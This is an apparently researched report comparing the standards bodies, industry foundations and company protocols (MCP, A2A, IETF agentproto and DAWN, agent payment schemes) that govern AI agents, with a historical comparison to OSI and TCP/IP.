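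Price is a problem mainly at ISO and the IEC, which sell their standards to help fund their work. A large company will hardly notice the cost, but a volunteer who maintains a free software library may not pay it, and can't legally paste the relevant page into a public bug report. Specifications first published elsewhere can stay free on the original publisher's website. ISO and the IEC could resolve most of the objection by giving free access to any standard that programmers have to implement.

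National bodies also choose the experts, so an engineer with a good idea but no connections may struggle to take part. The ITU's focus group is more open. According to the ITU, anyone from a member country can join for free, although only members can approve any resulting standards.

Giving every country a seat doesn't guarantee that they will all share the work. A Study Group 21 working party in May drew 55 people from nine countries (ITU, 2026), and 11 of its 13 new projects had editors only from Chinese organisations. Other countries were free to offer editors, so this is partly their own choice. Still, smaller countries may lack the money and specialists to follow dozens of drafts, and their votes have less influence if they first see a text when it is nearly finished.

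The formal bodies can also approve a standard before anyone has built two products that use it successfully. The ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact* describes a testbed that partly addresses this problem, at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which checks protocols, collaboration between agents, and security. But the academy was one of the two institutes that proposed F.748.93, so laboratories in other countries should repeat its tests with agents from different makers before businesses rely on the results.

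## The case for open technical bodies: the IETF, W3C and OpenID Foundation

When Elena's agent books a room through the hotel's MCP server, it sends the request over HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. TLS encrypts the connection, and an OAuth token shows what the agent may do. The IETF maintains all three standards. Supporters of open technical bodies argue that agent standards will consist largely of additions to these existing standards, and that the people who maintain them should write the additions.

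The IETF draws on people who know where existing protocols fail. Mark Nottingham, who chaired its HTTP group for many years, and Justin Richer, who wrote several OAuth standards, both joined the main discussion of agent protocols in July. The IETF also requires every standard to include a section on its security risks, and a team of volunteers checks drafts for weaknesses before approval.

People can take part in the IETF without a country's nomination. The IETF charges for meeting registration, but its mailing lists, where it settles its decisions, are free. A volunteer who maintains a small software library can object to a draft there on the same footing as an engineer from Google. The IETF also publishes its finished standards for free.

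Cullen Jennings, a Cisco engineer, made this case in the IETF article *Agentic AI communications* (January 2026). Jennings sees little need to standardise how people talk to their own agents, since each product does this differently, but argues that agents need standards for calling tools or other agents because the two sides often belong to different organisations. In Jennings's example, someone asks a chatbot about restaurants in Shenzhen, switches from typing to talking, and then has the chatbot book a table through another company's agent. The second agent needs a credential and part of the conversation, and the person may have to approve a payment.

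Jennings also argues that a standard with many contributors usually spreads further than one from a single vendor. The article offers no evidence for this, and MCP spread widely even though it began at one company. The argument about quality is better, because a group that includes telephone companies, browser makers and security specialists is likely to find faults that one company's engineers would miss.

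### From a draft to a standard

Anyone can post an Internet-Draft, a proposal with no official standing. A company can therefore truthfully announce that it has "submitted a draft to the IETF" even if nobody else supports the idea. Drafts lapse after six months unless updated. *AIPF* (2026), a June draft on agent communication, expires on 25 December.

If a topic attracts enough interest, its supporters can ask for a "birds of a feather" session, or BoF. The IETF's *Birds of a Feather (BOF)* describes these sessions as initial discussions, only some of which aim to form a working group. The chairs may ask for a show of hands, but the count doesn't decide the outcome, because anyone may attend and a company could fill the room with its own staff. The IETF looks instead for "rough consensus", which means that the group has dealt with the serious objections even if some people still disagree.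 The chairs confirm this consensus on the mailing list.

A working group also needs a charter, which sets out what it will write and what is out of scope. The steering group, whose members each oversee an area of the IETF's work, reviews the charter, publishes it for comment and then decides whether to approve it. A single member can block a charter until their objection is resolved.

The working group then adopts drafts and revises them in public. When its chairs think a text is ready, they hold a last call within the group. The steering group then holds one for the whole IETF, normally lasting two weeks, and votes on the text. If the steering group approves it, the text joins the numbered RFC series, which includes RFC 8693, the token-exchange standard. The IETF doesn't usually require working products before this first approval, so it shares some of the ITU's risk of approving a standard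 that nobody has built. However, engineers often test drafts together at the hackathon before each meeting.

### Montreal, Shenzhen and Vienna

The main agent proposal began with an informal side meeting that Jennings and Jonathan Rosenberg held in Montreal in November 2025. It drew 125 people in person and about as many online. In January, W3C's Dave Raggett summarised the resulting charter. The proposed group would write an overview of how the pieces fit together (the "framework"), a protocol for long-running sessions, and a protocol for agents to work together. The last would probably start from A2A.

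By then many other people were proposing work on agents. On 18 March 2026 the IETF held a coordination session in Shenzhen called "catalist". According to the Internet Society's *Coordinating Agent To Agent List of efforts (catalist)* (2026), the session was meant to summarise what W3C, the Linux Foundation and others were doing and identify work the IETF could take on, not to form a group.

At least three of the five exploratory sessions at the July meeting in Vienna concerned agents. One covered discovery. Another covered gateways that pass requests between agents and apply a company's policies. RIPE Labs' *Birds of a Feather at IETF 126 Vienna* (2026) explains that this session wasn't meant to form a group either. The third covered Jennings and Rosenberg's proposal, now called agentproto. Its supporters had dropped the separate protocol based on A2A and kept the session protocol and the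 framework.

*Agent Communication Protocols* (Krishnan, 2026), the formal request for the agentproto session, listed an expected attendance of 200, and 368 people came. The request names nine proponents. Of the eight whose employers are on record, three work for Huawei, two for Cisco, and one each for Alibaba, Nokia and China Mobile. None of them works for Anthropic or Google, where MCP and A2A began. Open membership lets the builders of those protocols take part but doesn't ensure that they lead the work.

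The proponents gave the example of a traveller on a business trip who tells an agent to "cancel the hotel, keep the flight". The cancellation has to reach every agent involved in the hotel booking and overtake any large file still transferring, without affecting the airline's agent. They argued that HTTP doesn't handle this because it treats each request separately, and proposed a session layer between agent protocols such as MCP and the connections underneath.

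### The show of hands

The chairs asked eight questions. These are the results in the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026):

| Question | Yes | No | No opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the problem well understood, solvable and useful to solve? | 124 | 72 | 14 |
| Is the need for interoperability clear? | 155 | 30 | 8 |
| Is the IETF the right place? | 158 | 30 | 14 |
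| Is the initial scope correct? | 38 | 124 | 40 |
| Are the initial deliverables correct? | 92 | 58 | 49 |
| Should the IETF form a group with this charter? | 154 | 51 | 5 |
| Would you write or review drafts? | 137 | 17 | 40 |
| Would you implement the protocols? | 42 | 28 | 40 |

Attendees wanted a group but rejected its proposed scope by more than three to one. Laurent Ciavaglia of Nokia, one of the proponents, warned against confusing "is it correct" with "is it complete". Some people who voted no wanted a narrower scope, and others wanted a broader one. Brian Trammell asked for the minimum set of building blocks, while Pamela Dingle thought the charter might be missing revocation, since a session is harder to revoke than to start.

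The last two rows should worry the proponents more, because over three times as many people offered to write or review drafts as offered to implement the protocols. The chairs added the question about implementing during the session, and only 110 people answered it, so it is a poor measure of demand. Some engineers may also have been unable to speak for their employers. Even so, 42 potential implementers in an audience of 368 is a weak start for a protocol that is useful only if both sides adopt it.

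Hayes (2026), in *IETF Bets on Agent Interoperability*, wrongly reported that the IETF had chartered agentproto "with strong consensus". According to the draft minutes, the show of hands was non-binding, and the session ended with plans for a new mailing list and further work on the charter. Orie Steele, one of the chairs, used an AI agent to compile the minutes from the note-takers' text and the chat, and the speakers' names still needed checking.

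### What the critics said

Several people complained that the charter didn't make clear what an agent is. Mike Blanche called the term very unclear, and Muhammad Jadoon asked whether the group could define it before defining problems. Krishnan's request describes an agent as autonomous, adaptive and intelligent, but a message to a hotel's server doesn't show whether the sender is any of these. Lionel Morand of Huawei replied that one of the group's drafts would settle the definitions.

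This would be good enough for a message format, because HTTP works the same way whether a browser or a script sends the request. It is less satisfactory for a charter, because if agents are "just programs talking to each other", as Trammell remarked, almost any software problem could fall within the group's scope.

Other critics thought the IETF was about to use a protocol to solve a problem that belongs to applications. Nottingham asked why this would be better than letting the programs at each end manage their own context. Richard Barnes pointed out that the established protocols for web pages, email and remote login have no way to pause and resume a session. He asked for an example of a session layer that does this in a simpler setting, but the minutes don't record one.

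Ted Hardie, who wasn't one of the proponents, gave the best reply. He suggested the group stop talking about sessions and describe the task as passing context between several parties that don't fully trust each other. Rosenberg accepted the change, which narrows the problem to something no single program can solve, such as cancelling Elena's taxi when each agent in the chain has its own label for the trip. Trammell thought a shared identifier with a few rules for passing it on might be worth standardising, which is a much smaller project than the one on the slides.

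Santosh Pallagatti asked what would motivate the MCP and A2A communities to rebuild on a new layer. Both protocols already managed context at scale, and MCP was about to remove its own sessions, which it did in a release five days later. Parisa Foroughi added that A2A already has a context identifier. The proponents answered that they wanted to supply parts for MCP and A2A to reuse. Dapeng Liu of Alibaba reported that someone from MCP had proposed a change to the charter. Rosenberg saw MCP's trouble with sessions as evidence that the problem needed a new protocol.

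MCP's maintainers could equally conclude that they no longer have the problem. It would require much less of them if agentproto defined what A2A's identifier means so that other protocols could use it. The IETF can also take over a specification that companies already use. In September 2025 it chartered a group for Domain Connect, which lets an online service change a customer's domain settings directly with the company that hosts them. The Internet Society's *New Working Groups* describes the task as standardising an existing industry specification. The IETF's *WG Review* for that group rules out new features, requires coordination with the OAuth group on security, and sets a June 2026 date for sending the text to the steering group. A stable part of MCP or A2A could follow the same route if its maintainers were willing to let the IETF control later changes.

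Stephen Farrell raised the most serious security problem, which is that the permissions agents would have to pass along are very complicated and nobody had yet shown that software could handle them safely. He suggested waiting until someone else had built a working example, then filling the gaps. Jennings conceded that some uses may be impossible to secure reasonably today, but saw this as a reason to involve the IETF. Both are probably right about part of the work. A label that identifies a trip carries little risk and could go ahead now, but a standard for passing on spending authority should wait for a working example.

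### What followed by November

The discovery proposal moved faster. At its July session, Eric Rescorla, who edited the current version of TLS, complained that the group would solve an easy problem and had no plan for the difficult ones, according to IETF minutes (2026). There was still enough support to continue, and APNIC's *AI, IPv6, and the future Internet at IETF 126* (2026) expected a proposal at the November meeting. The steering group took up the charter in August.

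The ballot published under the IETF's *Discovery of Agents With Names* (2026) gives an example of security review. The draft charter said the group would "consider" protecting the confidentiality and integrity of the information that agents exchange. On 31 August, Roman Danyliw blocked the draft, asking whether this wording would let the group ignore both. He also asked what the charter meant by "minimum discovery information".

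The charter that the IETF had approved by 22 October addresses much of this. The group, called DAWN, must now protect the integrity of all discovery information, so that nobody can alter an address in transit and send Elena's agent to a thief. The minimum information includes an agent's type, how to reach it, which protocol it uses and what services it offers. The charter no longer mentions confidentiality, though it calls for existing protocols that support any privacy the work needs. That seems reasonable for public information, but an agent's questions can still reveal what its owner is looking for.

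DAWN will cover finding agents on a local network (such as all the agents in a shop), within an organisation, and at a known partner over the internet. It may build on DNS, the system that translates domain names into network addresses. Its charter excludes searching the wider internet, ranking agents, managing their identities and judging whether to trust them. Elena's agent could use the result to find the agents of a hotel chain where she is already a member, but not to find a good hotel in Lisbon.

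Rescorla's complaint is therefore accurate, but it isn't a strong reason to stop. So few agents publish Agent Cards that a search standard would give users little to search yet. The group is also more likely to finish a narrow task.

DAWN was therefore already active when the IETF met in San Francisco from 14 to 20 November. The status of agentproto is less clear. DAWN's charter names it as an example of the working groups DAWN will coordinate with, and the November agenda for a new session called AUDIT lists it as related work. Neither reference shows that agentproto has an approved charter or how its supporters have revised the scope that attendees rejected in July.

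The IETF's agenda for AUDIT separates auditing from ordinary logging and takes its cases from individual users, companies setting up cloud services, and audio and text conversations. Naveed Ihsanullah had pointed out a related gap in July. Sessions end and credentials expire, so an audit is useful only if an investigator can still find out who was responsible for the agent. A record that a taxi firm can't trace to anyone, for example, would do little for Elena a year later. Ihsanullah doubted that the existing identity work would cover this, because it deals with credentials for running programs rather than a lasting owner.

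### W3C, the OpenID Foundation and the division of work

W3C's agent work is at an earlier stage and takes place mainly in community groups, which anyone can join for free. These groups' reports are not W3C standards, and a formal working group has to take up the work before it can become one. The AI Agent Protocol Community Group's mailing list had 132 messages in October, up from four in June, according to W3C's *public-agentprotocol@w3.org Mail Archives*. This activity may not lead to specifications that anyone uses.

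A second group, the Semantic Agent Communication Community Group, plans a formal vocabulary for agents, which could eventually supply the common terms for skills that A2A lacks. The group will struggle to persuade hotels to use its vocabulary when a language model can often guess what they mean without it.

OAuth leaves many choices to whoever installs it. The OpenID Foundation builds on it by writing narrower rules for purposes such as signing in to websites or sharing bank data. The Foundation also runs conformance tests and lists the products that pass, which the IETF doesn't do. One input to its work, Dick Hardt's version of AAuth, includes a "mission", which links many interactions to a single goal. Hardt told the July session that this might suit agents better than a session between two parties. Hardie replied that a label connecting a request to a mission should stay separate from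 a token that permits an action. If the two bodies ignored that advice, they could easily write different rules for the same trip.

For now, the groups overlap less than their number suggests. Flanagan (2026), in *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, found less direct duplication between W3C and the IETF than people might expect. The IETF's AIPREF group is writing a way for publishers to state whether AI systems may use their pages, for example for training. It does not cover enforcement, and it leaves the job of identifying visiting programs to Web Bot Auth. The IETF slides for agentproto divided much of the remaining work in a similar way.

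| Task | Where people are working on it | Standing in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding agents | IETF, DAWN | Working group since October |
| Passing context between agents | IETF, agentproto | Scope in dispute after the July session |
| Gateways between agents | IETF, DMSC | Exploratory session in July |
| Auditing agents' actions | IETF, AUDIT | Exploratory session on the November agenda |
| Identity of running programs | IETF, WIMSE | Working group |
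| Permissions | IETF, OAuth | Working group |
| Signed visits to websites | IETF, Web Bot Auth | Working group |
| Publishers' preferences | IETF, AIPREF | Working group |
| Shared vocabulary | W3C community group | Draft charter |
| Login and stricter uses of OAuth | OpenID Foundation | Existing standards; AAuth under discussion |
| Messages to tools and other agents | Linux Foundation, MCP and A2A | In wide use |

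This division lets specialists work on what they know, but a company building a booking agent has to follow the work in most of the table's rows and combine the results. The framework in agentproto's proposal was supposed to explain how to do that. Eliot Lear warned in July that such documents can go unused, and recalled one that arguably nobody ever deployed. A tested example of one booking, with the exact version of each standard it uses, would probably help developers more. The IETF could publish such an example but couldn't make the work in the last row fit it. According to the July slides, agentproto can coordinate with MCP and A2A but "cannot direct" them.

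## The case for industry foundations and company protocols

Companies that run agents on a large scale often find a protocol's faults before a committee does. MCP's sessions, for example, became more expensive to support as traffic grew. Tool calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August 2026, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026). MCP's maintainers removed sessions in July 2026, while engineers at the IETF were still debating whether agents needed a new protocol to manage them.

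Supporters of industry foundations want those who build AI agents to write the specifications, test them in real products and then hand them to a neutral owner. Without a neutral owner, OpenAI would have to build ChatGPT on a protocol that Anthropic could change to suit Claude.

### How MCP and A2A left their makers

MCP began in the summer of 2024, when David Soria Parra of Anthropic pitched the idea to a colleague, Justin Spahr-Summers. Anthropic published it that November and introduced a formal procedure for changing it in July 2025. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund with its own board inside the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the new foundation, with support from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services (AWS), Cloudflare and Bloomberg.

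Google launched the A2A protocol in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. IBM merged its rival Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August 2025, and A2A joined the Agentic AI Foundation a year later.

Neutral ownership can't explain MCP's early success. When Anthropic donated the protocol, it already had 97 million monthly downloads and support in ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot, according to the announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2025). Anthropic's competitors had therefore adopted it while Anthropic still owned it. Neutrality may have made closer cooperation easier afterwards. In January 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic released MCP Apps, a joint extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) credits the foundation for the release, but Nalley chairs the foundation's board and has an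 interest in that conclusion. IBM gave up its own protocol two months after A2A left Google, which is better evidence that neutrality helps companies cooperate.

Current figures show rapid growth but are hard to convert into user numbers. *Two Years of MCP Builders* (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026) reports more than 700 million downloads of MCP's software libraries in the 30 days to 23 November, up from about 90 million a month a year earlier. Automated systems may download a library each time they rebuild a program, so one developer can account for thousands of downloads. The ChatGPT figure is a multiple of its January level, but the foundation doesn't give that level.

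In its *MCP leaderboard*, the product analytics company PostHog found that Anthropic's models accounted for 64.8% of a week's activity on its MCP server and OpenAI's for 32.1%. The data come from one company's server, and most agents' models are self-reported, but they show competitors' agents using the same protocol to reach the same tools.

The evidence for A2A is thinner. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) counted more than 150 supporting organisations in April, and the foundation gave the same figure in August, but an organisation can support a protocol without using it much. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) gives a more convincing example. Huawei has made A2A the standard link between its phone assistant, Celia, and the agents inside apps, and WeChat is adopting it so that people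 can start messages and calls through an assistant.

### What members pay for

The foundation grew from 146 members in February 2026 to 305 in October. The Agentic AI Foundation membership page lists four tiers, with these prices for companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Fee | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | Guaranteed seat on the governing board; limited to eight members and now closed |
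| Gold | $200,000 | Helps elect one shared seat on the board |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on staff numbers | May nominate people for committees and join working groups |
| Associate | Free | No vote or board seat; open to approved non-profits, universities and government bodies |

The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides how to spend the foundation's money, which members to recruit and which new projects to accept. The foundation's *Governing Board* page lists eight people, one each from AWS, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Cloudflare, Anthropic, Bloomberg and Shopify. The person from Shopify represents the Gold members. A separate technical committee, with one representative from each Platinum member, reviews proposed projects.

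None of these fees buys a vote on MCP's specification. Under the Model Context Protocol governance rules, maintainers hold their seats as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and keep them when they change jobs. Six core maintainers and two lead maintainers vote on changes. The lead maintainers can also veto any decision, and they appoint and remove the core maintainers. Only the lead maintainers can propose changes to the governance rules. Those changes then need approval from two-thirds of the core maintainers, counting the leads, and from the Linux Foundation's legal entity for projects.

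In March 2026, A2A's steering committee had eight seats, each belonging to a named company, including Google, Microsoft, Cisco and AWS. MCP's maintainers chose individual seats instead, to prevent any one organisation from capturing the project. Company seats at least make it obvious whose interests a vote may reflect, while an outsider has to look up where each MCP maintainer works.

### Getting a change into MCP

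Suppose an engineer at the Lisbon hotel wants to propose Kraishan's idea that agents should ask for consent again when an MCP server moves to a new host. She doesn't have to be a member of the foundation. Under the Model Context Protocol guidelines, she should take the idea to the relevant working group and persuade it to sponsor her proposal. If she finds no sponsor within 180 days, the maintainers set the proposal aside, though she can revive it later.

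She then writes a design document that sets out her reasons, the alternatives, any objections and the effects on security. She also needs a working prototype that reviewers can run. The core and lead maintainers start reviewing proposals six months before each release, and they vote over seven days. More than half of all eligible voters must approve, so with eight voters she needs five. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against the proposal.

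If she wins, she still has to add the final wording and a conformance test that her prototype passes. Every "must" and "should" in the text needs a check or a documented reason for not having one.

MCP's prototype rule gives it an advantage over the ITU and the IETF, which can both approve a specification that nobody has built. But the rule requires only one implementation, which the proposal's supporters may write themselves. A second team might read the same text differently and build something incompatible. Requiring two prototypes from unrelated teams for any change that affects security could catch this problem.

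### Payment protocols and the buyer's consent

Companies have also written several protocols for payments by agents, but none is close to becoming the dominant one. Before the hotel charges Elena's card, it wants evidence that she agreed to the purchase. The main protocols differ in how much evidence they provide.

| Scheme | Who wrote it | Who governs it | What it shows about consent |
|---|---|---|---|
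| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google | FIDO Alliance, which is developing it further | The buyer signed for this purchase or set limits in advance |
| Verifiable Intent | Mastercard, with Google | FIDO Alliance, which is developing it further | What the buyer authorised the agent to do |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | OpenAI and Stripe | OpenAI and Stripe, as founding maintainers | The buyer confirmed the order on the AI company's platform |
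| Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa | Visa | Very little; the signature identifies the agent |
| EMVCo draft framework | EMVCo | The card networks that own EMVCo | Would let the parties to a card payment see what the buyer authorised |
| x402 | Coinbase | The x402 Foundation, which Coinbase and Cloudflare announced in 2025 | Only that someone with the wallet's key approved the payment |

In AP2, the buyer consents by signing a mandate, which states what they have agreed to. If Elena is looking at her phone, she can sign for one particular room at €175 a night. The protocol also covers purchases made while the buyer is away, such as when an agent buys concert tickets the moment they go on sale (Nawrocki, 2026). Elena might sign in advance for any double room in Lisbon at up to €180 a night, and the agent would book one when it found it.

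These two kinds of mandate give the hotel different evidence. The hotel can show that Elena chose the room if she signed for the room itself. If she signed only the limits, it can show that €175 was within them, but not that she would have accepted a windowless room beside the lift. A planted review could also steer her agent to a worse hotel at the same price without invalidating any signature.

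The FIDO Alliance is the industry association behind passkeys, which let people sign in with a fingerprint or a PIN instead of a password. It has two groups working on agents, one on authentication and delegated authority and the other on payments. According to its *Standards for Trusted Agentic Interactions*, the payments group will evaluate and further develop AP2 and Verifiable Intent, so the final standard may differ from what Google and Mastercard wrote. FIDO's chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, argues in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that purchases by agents need cryptographic proof of what a human authorised and within what limits.

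EMVCo, the body behind the chip card standards, has published its draft framework for comment. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that merchants, card issuers and networks don't routinely tell each other what the consumer authorised an agent to do. The framework would give them a way to share this information, which would help Elena's bank decide who should pay when she disputes a charge.

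x402 is simpler. It uses a little-used HTTP response, number 402, which means "payment required". When an agent asks for a weather forecast, the server can reply with a price of one cent. The agent signs a payment, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar, and repeats the request with the payment attached. The server checks it and sends the forecast. This suits very small purchases, for which nobody wants a signed mandate each time. But the hotel would learn nothing about Elena from it, and if her agent overspent, x402 itself would have no record of the limit she had set.

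### Does corporate money control the result?

The day after the foundation's launch, Melvin Carvalho wrote on a W3C mailing list that it looked like "a pay for access model". Joshua Cornejo (2025) replied that W3C and the Eclipse Foundation also charge fees, which mostly pay administrative staff. This is a fair point about fees, but it doesn't address how the foundation distributes seats.

The foundation announced at least 29 new Gold members in 2026. At the listed price, they together pay about $5.8 million, roughly twice the $2.8 million that eight Platinum members pay. They share one board seat with the earlier Gold members. The founding companies' advantage therefore comes from joining first as well as from paying more per member, since a company can't buy a permanent seat today.

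The Platinum companies can use their seats to decide which protocols the foundation hosts and promotes. This gives them considerable influence over the agenda, though they can't dictate a protocol's wording. Money doesn't always bring influence at lower levels, either. *A Stronger Voice* (Pineda, 2026) describes members who arrived with useful experience but found the route to contributing "foggy".

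The maintainers control MCP's wording. Soria Parra, one of the two people with a veto, and Paul Carleton, a core maintainer, both work for Anthropic. Nick Cooper, another core maintainer, works for OpenAI and sits on the foundation's board. This doesn't show that they vote as their employers want. But if Anthropic disliked a change that every other company supported, one of its employees would have the formal power to stop it.

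Supporters can reply that MCP's open licence allows anyone to copy the specification and develop it separately. If Anthropic abused its position, Google and OpenAI could do this together and take many users with them. Nobody would follow a copy made by the hotel in Lisbon, so the licence protects the hotel only when its interests match those of a large company. MCP's veto is also hard to reconcile with the US government's definition of a voluntary consensus standard, which requires balance and a right of appeal. The foundation could fix much of this by letting a large majority of core maintainers overrule a veto, and by giving project maintainers some of the seats on its technical committee.

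### Rivals, mergers and competition law

The merger of IBM's protocol with A2A reduced the number of agent protocols, but the number of payment protocols has grown. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) advises merchants not to wait for a single winner, because there probably won't be one. A hotel that accepts four payment protocols needs four sets of software, each with its own updates and faults.

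The hotel's payment company can take on some of this work by connecting to all four schemes once, on behalf of thousands of merchants. The payment companies are also trying to connect their schemes to each other. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, reports that they aim to make transactions simpler for agent platforms and marketplaces while keeping strong safeguards. But translating between schemes can lose information. If a mandate with a €180 limit became a plain card payment on the way, the hotel would no longer see the limit.

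The foundation itself may add to the number of protocols. In September it introduced a "Sandbox" stage for young projects, because its old entry rules required wide use. Surtani (2026), in *Catch Them Early*, writes that a foundation with such rules "only ever admits work that has already won". A Sandbox project needs a named maintainer, a working implementation, and either early outside interest or a credible argument that it should exist. It then has twelve months to apply for the next stage, which requires production use by two unrelated organisations. If it misses the deadline, the technical committee considers closing it. This is a sensible way to let new ideas in, provided the committee is willing to close weak projects and ask similar ones to merge.

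Competition law limits how far rivals can go in organizing the market themselves. Visa and Mastercard may agree on how a message records Elena's consent, but not on what to charge for carrying it. Votes on technical standards can also raise antitrust problems. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head*, a 1988 US Supreme Court case, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had recruited 230 people to a standards meeting to keep plastic pipe out of the electrical code. They won by 394 votes to 390, and the Court held that antitrust law applied to their conduct. The biggest agent makers would run a similar risk if they packed a vote to pass a rule that only their own products could meet.

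Most work on message formats is safe from this problem, especially if anyone can take part and use the result. Rules that exclude some agents are riskier. If the large hotel chains agreed to refuse any agent without a certain credential, a small agent maker could call it a boycott. A security threshold set by NIST would carry less risk, since each chain could decide separately whether to adopt it.

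### Security after launch

MCP came out in November 2024 and added authorisation rules four months later. The delay is less worrying because many early servers ran on the user's own computer and, according to the project's timeline, support for remote servers arrived in the same March 2025 release as the rules. But A2A took eleven months to add signed Agent Cards, which are still optional.

Some of MCP's problems come from its design. With OAuth, developers traditionally register a program with a service before the two connect, but MCP lets programs connect to servers they have never used before. Nalley concedes that attackers can exploit this by tricking people into granting access. The maintainers have worked on several remedies, including a published document that identifies a program. Adoption of better logins is incomplete even at PostHog, which tracks it closely. Its page shows 83.9%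 of agents signing in with OAuth and 16.1% with a personal API key.

Companies can repair a protocol quickly after launch, but software installed before the repair may keep the fault for years. MCP's rule that every proposal must discuss its security effects helps with new features. The IETF also requires a review by outside security specialists. MCP's guidelines don't, though the foundation has enough money to pay for one.

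### People without a seat

The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reports that NIST and Mozilla joined it as associates this autumn, and TechIntelPro lists Consumer Reports among those that joined in the spring. Associates can take part in technical work and propose working groups, but they cannot vote. The Gates Foundation joined at Gold level, which few consumer groups could afford. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair the FIDO Alliance's payments group, and the alliance said the first chairs of its authentication group came from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI.

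Supporters of the foundations can argue that banks and merchants also lose money to fraud, so they have good reason to protect customers from it. That argument holds for a stolen card, but it is weaker when Elena's agent stays within her limits and books a room she would never have chosen, because the hotel, the bank and the agent's maker would all prefer that she pay. People who have never used an agent have even less say, though their details could leak if someone else's agent breaks into a hotel's system. The foundation could let its associates elect a board member, and FIDO could give consumer groups a vote on the rules that decide what counts as consent.

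## Speed and adoption: what the history of internet standards shows

Backers of company protocols predict that an agent standard from ISO, the ITU or a government agency would arrive too late and that few developers would use it. Supporters of formal standards reply that governments can create demand by buying products that follow a standard, and that a hurried protocol is hard to replace once thousands of companies depend on it. Both sides can find support in the contest from the 1970s to the 1990s over how computers should exchange data. Many governments and large computer companies backed ISO's candidate, a family of standards called Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), but it lost to TCP/IP, the pair of protocols on which the internet still runs.

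### How OSI and TCP/IP diverged

In 1975 an international group of network researchers submitted a design to the CCITT, the forerunner of the ITU's standards arm. The telephone engineers who dominated the committee rejected it as too risky and untested. According to the historian Andrew Russell's *OSI*, in IEEE Spectrum, Vint Cerf, the group's first chairman, then resigned and joined Bob Kahn at ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, where they turned a design they had published in 1974 into TCP/IP. IP moves packets of data from one network to the next, and TCP puts them back in order and makes sure none are missing. Many of the other researchers, Russell writes, went to ISO, which accepted a British proposal for OSI in 1977.

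OSI's founders wanted computers from different makers to work together, so that customers wouldn't depend on IBM or the telephone monopolies. They divided the job into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to applications such as email at the top, which let separate committees write protocols for each. IBM also sent delegates, and an American participant recalled that they played the others "like a violin".

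The engineers also disagreed about the design. Those from the computer industry wanted each packet to travel independently, whereas those from telephone companies wanted the two ends to set up a connection first, as in a phone call. OSI kept both as options, which made the standards larger and more complicated.

ISO published the seven-layer model in 1984, and protocols for individual layers followed. By then, the ARPANET, an ARPA-funded research network, was already running TCP/IP. ARPA had stopped supporting the network's older protocol on 1 January 1983, so its contractors had to switch or lose their connections. The forced switch was manageable because the network was small. The TCP/IP internet had 235 host computers in May 1982, according to History of Computer Communications' *The Department of Defense*.

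### The US government's OSI mandate

The US government paid for TCP/IP and then told its own agencies to buy OSI. In February 1985 the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found few functional differences between TCP and the equivalent OSI protocol. It still advised the Defense Department to move eventually to OSI alone. The department agreed, expecting international standards to save money and connect more systems, though it acknowledged that no company yet sold the OSI products it needed.

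In September 1986, NIST, then called the National Bureau of Standards, brought together 19 government organisations to write the Government OSI Profile (GOSIP), a selection of OSI protocols for agencies to specify in their contracts. The government published it in August 1988 as Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 146, according to History of Computer Communications' *The NBS in Action*. From August 1990, agencies had to specify GOSIP whenever they bought new networking products that did the same jobs as the GOSIP protocols.

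The rule covered purchases, so an agency could buy OSI software and keep using TCP/IP. Even the Corporation for Open Systems, which existed to promote and test OSI products, chose TCP/IP for its own office network in 1987 because its computer supplier didn't yet support OSI. The number of TCP/IP hosts rose from 1,961 in October 1985 to 56,000 in October 1988, doubling about every seven and a half months.

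In 1993, at the request of the Office of Management and Budget, NIST set up the Federal Internetworking Requirements Panel to review the policy. The panel's draft of January 1994 recommended treating IETF standards as equal to those of formal international bodies. Bradner, a member of the IETF's steering group, welcomed this in *Not Just GOSIP Anymore* (1994). NASA's *IETF29 FIRP Slides*, by the panel member Milo Medin, record 81 comments, with American organisations two to one in favour and foreign ones three to one against. Britain, Japan and several other countries had published GOSIPs of their own, which may explain the foreign opposition.

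The requirement ended in May 1995 with NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995), less than five years after it took effect. Agencies could then choose open standards from the IETF, the ITU or ISO.

### Why TCP/IP won

The most familiar explanation for OSI's failure is that its committees were too slow. Russell partly agrees. Any interested party had a right to take part, and he says this openness let in incompatible aims and delaying tactics. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI supporter, gave a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" and received a standing ovation.

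Crocker (2026), in *A revolution in Internet point-of-view*, blames the demand for unanimity. Crocker, who took part in early internet work, recalls that OSI's committees combined everyone's wish lists, while internet engineers kept only what the lists had in common. This criticism has less force today because ISO can now approve a standard over a minority's objections. Crocker also concedes that most internet standards now take years.

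Delay explains less of OSI's loss to TCP/IP than it seems to. ISO took seven years to get from the British proposal to the published model, while TCP/IP took nine years from the 1974 paper to the ARPANET switch. But TCP/IP's designers had a working network by the end of that time, while OSI's designers had a plan for writing protocols.

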